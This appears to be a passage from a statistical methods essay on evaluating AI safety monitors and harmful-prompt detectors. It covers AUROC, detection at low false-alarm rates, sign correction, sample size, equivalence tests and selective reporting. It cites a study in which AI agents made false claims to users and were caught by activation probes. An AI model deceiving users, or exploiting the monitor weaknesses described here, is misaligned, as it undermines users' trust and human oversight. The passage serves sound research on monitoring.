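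Detection can also change sharply between two strict false-alarm limits. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, had AI agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, and an automated judge marked the runs in which an agent made false claims to the user. They trained a probe on the activations of a separate model as it processed the transcripts. On 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims at a 1% false-alarm limit, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

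These false-alarm limits apply to single turns, while the detection rates are for whole runs, which averaged 16 turns. The probe could therefore have flagged more than 1% of honest runs. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the case counts suggest, that share can be at most about 2.6%. The probe missed 81% of the cases at this threshold and would miss at least as many at any stricter one, so a higher share would have put the AUROC more than 0.021 below 1.

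Accuracy has the same weakness as AUROC. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before it classifies can improve its accuracy but lower its detection rate at very low false-alarm rates. If reasoning raises a prompted judge's accuracy to that of a classifier, the judge may still be a much worse monitor.

### Why not report only the detection rate?

The detection rate at a strict false-positive limit is much noisier than AUROC. With 750 harmless prompts, the threshold for a 1% limit depends on only the seven or eight highest scores among them. For the mean-difference direction on one Qwen model, the 95% interval was 0.966 to 0.980 for AUROC and 49.5% to 76.3% for the detection rate. The 18.9% figure in AgentDecept comes from 7 of 37 runs, and its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 34%.

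In drug discovery, researchers want a method to put active molecules at the very top of a ranked list, much as a monitor should catch failures with few false alarms. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* argues that AUROC, averaged over many datasets, predicts this ability better than measures designed for the purpose, because it uses all the data. The argument depends on the detection curves having a typical shape on average. But a real difference between Llorente-Saguer's two supervised methods at low false-alarm rates remained after averaging over 12 models.

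As a compromise, Cunningham and colleagues average the detection rate over low false-alarm rates, a measure that *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) also uses. Half the score comes from false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 1%, and half from rates between 1% and 10%. This average is less noisy than the detection rate at a single limit, but an operator still needs the detection rate at the limit the monitor will use.

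### Signs chosen with the test labels

Reversing a score's sign changes its AUROC from *A* to 1 − *A*. Llorente-Saguer reports the larger of these two values, the "effective AUROC", for the methods without harmful examples, so a score with an AUROC of 0.35 would appear as 0.65.

An operator would need labelled failures to know that the sign was wrong, as with Luo and colleagues' reversed attack score. Without those labels, the operator would deploy the zero-shot detector with an AUROC of 0.35.

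Choosing a method's sign separately for each model can also create an apparent signal in an average. Suppose a method scores 0.35 on six models and 0.65 on the other six. With one fixed sign, its average is 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Flipping the sign for the first six models turns each 0.35 into 0.65, which raises the average to 0.65.

The random direction in Llorente-Saguer's study shows how large this effect can be. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the other, so its expected AUROC without the correction is 0.5. With the correction, its AUROC averaged 0.641, higher than both the angle score and perplexity.

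The best sign also varied between datasets. For the Llama model without instruction training, the study lists the angle score's effective AUROC for six pairings of a harmful dataset with a harmless one. Their average, weighted by the number of prompt pairs, is 0.617, but the listed AUROC for all the data together is 0.534. The two figures would be equal if the sign were the same throughout, so some of the six must use the opposite sign from the others, and no single detector could achieve all six.

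Effective AUROC does address the narrower question of whether a score contains any information about harm, and Llorente-Saguer openly explains how the correction works. But estimating a zero-shot detector's performance requires fixing the score's sign in advance. For the angle score, the obvious choice is to flag larger angles, since they indicate less typical prompts. Reversing the sign would flag the most typical prompts instead.

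### What a small test can miss

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, which measures how much the result would vary between random test sets of the same size. For an AUROC of *A*, with n_u unsafe and n_s safe cases, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n_u − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_u n_s)}

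Q₁ is the chance that two random unsafe cases both outrank a random safe one, and Q₂ is the chance that one unsafe case outranks two safe ones. Researchers can estimate both from the data or use the approximations

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.90, these give 0.818 and 0.853. With 50 unsafe and 50 safe cases, the expression in square brackets is 0.09 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426 = 2.58. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives 0.032. The table shows other sample sizes for the same AUROC.

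| Unsafe cases | Safe cases | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.032 | 0.84–0.96 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.84–0.96 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.89–0.91 |

Adding 950 safe cases to the smallest test barely improves the estimate, because the 50 unsafe cases limit its precision. The approximations assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar results.

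Standard errors of this size make it easy to miss a real difference. Suppose a supervised classifier has a true AUROC of 0.925 and a zero-shot predictor has one of 0.90, and researchers test each on a separate sample. According to Hanley and McNeil's table, the researchers need 960 unsafe and 960 safe cases per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 50 of each, the same calculation gives a chance of about 12%, so most studies of that size would find no significant difference even though the classifier is better.

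Testing both methods on the same cases helps, because a hard case tends to be hard for both. The standard error of the difference is then

SE_D = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. If both standard errors are 0.032, SE_D is 0.045 for separate samples and 0.020 for the same cases with *r* = 0.8. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases it takes to distinguish AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. For continuous scores on the same cases, the number in each group fell from 2,807 with a weak correlation between the tests to 909 with a strong one.

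### Testing for equivalence

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, a statistics tutorial, explains that a non-significant result means only that a test found too little evidence of a difference, so a difference may still exist. A test can show that a difference is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual method, called two one-sided tests. The researchers first choose a margin *M*, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. If *D* is the supervised classifier's AUROC minus the zero-shot predictor's, they then calculate

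z₁ = (M − D) / SE_D and z₂ = (M + D) / SE_D

A large z₁ is evidence that the zero-shot predictor is not worse by *M* or more, and a large z₂ is evidence that it is not better by *M* or more. If both exceed 1.645, the methods are equivalent within the margin at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for *D* lies entirely between −*M* and *M*.

Suppose the classifier has an AUROC of 0.91 and the zero-shot predictor has one of 0.90 on the same cases, with *r* = 0.8 and a margin of 0.02. The table uses the standard errors for an AUROC of 0.90.

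| Test set | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unsafe, 50 safe | −0.023 to 0.043 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 unsafe, 1,000 safe | 0.003 to 0.017 | Yes | Yes |

The small test finds no significant difference, but it does not rule out that the classifier is better by 0.04. The large test finds a significant difference that is smaller than the margin, so two methods can be both significantly different and equivalent.

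The researchers must fix the margin before they see the result. Otherwise, after the small test, they could choose a margin of 0.05 and declare the methods equivalent because the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. To be defensible, the margin should be based on the harm that extra failures would cause. For a service that receives 100,000 unsafe requests a year, a margin of two percentage points in detection rate means accepting up to 2,000 more missed requests a year.

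The test of z₁, called a non-inferiority test, is sufficient if the only question is whether the zero-shot predictor is good enough to replace the classifier. The medical study *Physicians’ Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index* used one with a margin of 0.01 in AUROC.

Such narrow margins require a lot of data. If two methods both have a true AUROC of 0.90 and are tested on the same cases with *r* = 0.8, a study needs about 435 unsafe and 435 safe cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.02. With *r* = 0.5, it needs about 1,090 of each. Halving the margin to 0.01 would quadruple these numbers.

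### Equivalence in detection rate

Even a narrow margin in AUROC may be too loose for comparing monitors. Llorente-Saguer's two supervised methods differ by 0.007 in AUROC, well within a margin of 0.02, but one has a detection rate 9 percentage points higher. A study of monitors should therefore set its margin on the detection rate at the relevant false-alarm limit.

The formulas above do not cover detection rates, but researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, a technique called the bootstrap. *pROC*, a paper on a software package for comparing AUROCs, describes a version that is easy to adapt:

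1. Score the same unsafe and safe cases with both methods.
2. Draw a new sample of unsafe cases at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and do the same for safe cases. Use the same draws for both methods.
3. Set each method's threshold to flag 1% of the drawn safe cases, then record the difference in detection rate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and check whether the middle 90% of the differences lies within the margin.

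If several cases come from the same conversation or attack template, researchers should draw whole groups rather than individual cases, because related cases provide less information than independent ones. Gao did this when comparing a monitor that used observable information with one that used both that information and activations. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the combined monitor's detection rate was 26.5 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 15.3 to 42.7. At 10%, the difference was 7.6 points, with an interval of −1.9 to 22.1. Someone who saw only the second result could report no significant difference, even though the interval includes a gap of 22 points.

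These methods measure only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test cases. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains, for example, that the widely used DeLong test for comparing two AUROCs assumes that both models are fixed and that the test cases are independent of the training data. A probe trained on a different 100 labels might score higher or lower, so a claim about what 100 labels can achieve requires training the probe on several samples of 100.

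Cross-validation trains a model several times, but the training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured the effect by comparing models whose true performance was equal. The two most common tests should have found a difference 5% of the time. They found one about 19% of the time with ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time when the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times. The tests underestimate the uncertainty, and the same mistake could make an interval so narrow that two methods wrongly pass an equivalence test.

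Zeng and colleagues found that 54% of 1,875 biomedical studies that compared models did not clearly report a significance test or a confidence interval.

### Choosing a favourable comparison

A study that tests several zero-shot methods on several datasets has many chances to find a tie. The table shows AUROCs from Llorente-Saguer's study for an instruction-trained Qwen3.5 model, with the sign correction applied to the angle scores.

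| Method | JailbreakBench and XSTest | HarmBench and Alpaca | All test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from harmless average (zero-shot) | 0.965 | 0.690 | 0.758 |
| Two-class angle (supervised) | 0.808 | 0.880 | 0.915 |
| Mean difference (supervised) | 0.944 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Soft-AUC (supervised) | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.979 |

A paper that reported only the results on the first pair of datasets would be accurate but very misleading. The zero-shot method beat all three supervised methods on that pair, but was far behind them on the test data as a whole. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 0.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 79.4% for Soft-AUC.

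Choosing a different zero-shot method for each dataset has a similar effect. On the Qwen2.5 model without instruction training, the main direction of harmless variation averaged 0.652 over six pairs of datasets and the angle score averaged 0.655. Taking the better of the two on each pair raises the average to 0.729. An operator with new traffic would not know which method to choose, so the higher figure does not describe a detector that anyone could deploy. Researchers can avoid this by choosing one method before testing and reporting its results on every dataset.

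A weak supervised rival can also produce a tie. Llorente-Saguer ran three guard models on the same prompts:

| Guard model | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

A zero-shot predictor that caught 30% of these harmful prompts could appear to match a guard model with nine billion parameters. It would still miss about 70% of them, while WildGuard misses 0.4%. A supervised classifier trained on very few labels would be just as easy to match. Researchers should therefore compare a zero-shot method with the strongest supervised classifier they can obtain or train, and say how they chose it.

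### Wording that fits the evidence

The claim a study can make depends on the two scores and on the interval for the difference between them. The table assumes that the study fixed a margin in advance and tested both methods on the same cases.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Two similar scores without an interval | "The scores were similar on this test set" |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | "No difference detected, but the classifier could be better by up to 0.04" |
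| The interval rules out only that the zero-shot method is worse by the margin or more | "Not worse by more than the stated margin on this distribution" |
| The whole 90% interval for AUROC lies within the margin | "Equivalent in AUROC within the stated margin on this distribution" |
| The whole 90% interval for the detection rate lies within the margin | "Equivalent in detection rate at 1% false alarms, within the stated margin, on this distribution" |
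| The whole interval lies beyond the margin on one side | "Worse (or better) by more than the stated margin on this distribution" |

Each of these statements should also name the supervised classifier, since equivalence to ShieldGemma is a much weaker claim than equivalence to WildGuard.

A test result depends on the harmless cases as well as the harmful ones. ShieldGemma caught 95.4% of AdvBench's harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate when the harmless cases were ordinary Alpaca prompts. It caught 26.4% of the same requests when the harmless cases were XSTest's prompts, which sound alarming but are harmless. A zero-shot predictor could therefore do much worse than ShieldGemma on the first test and match it on the second.
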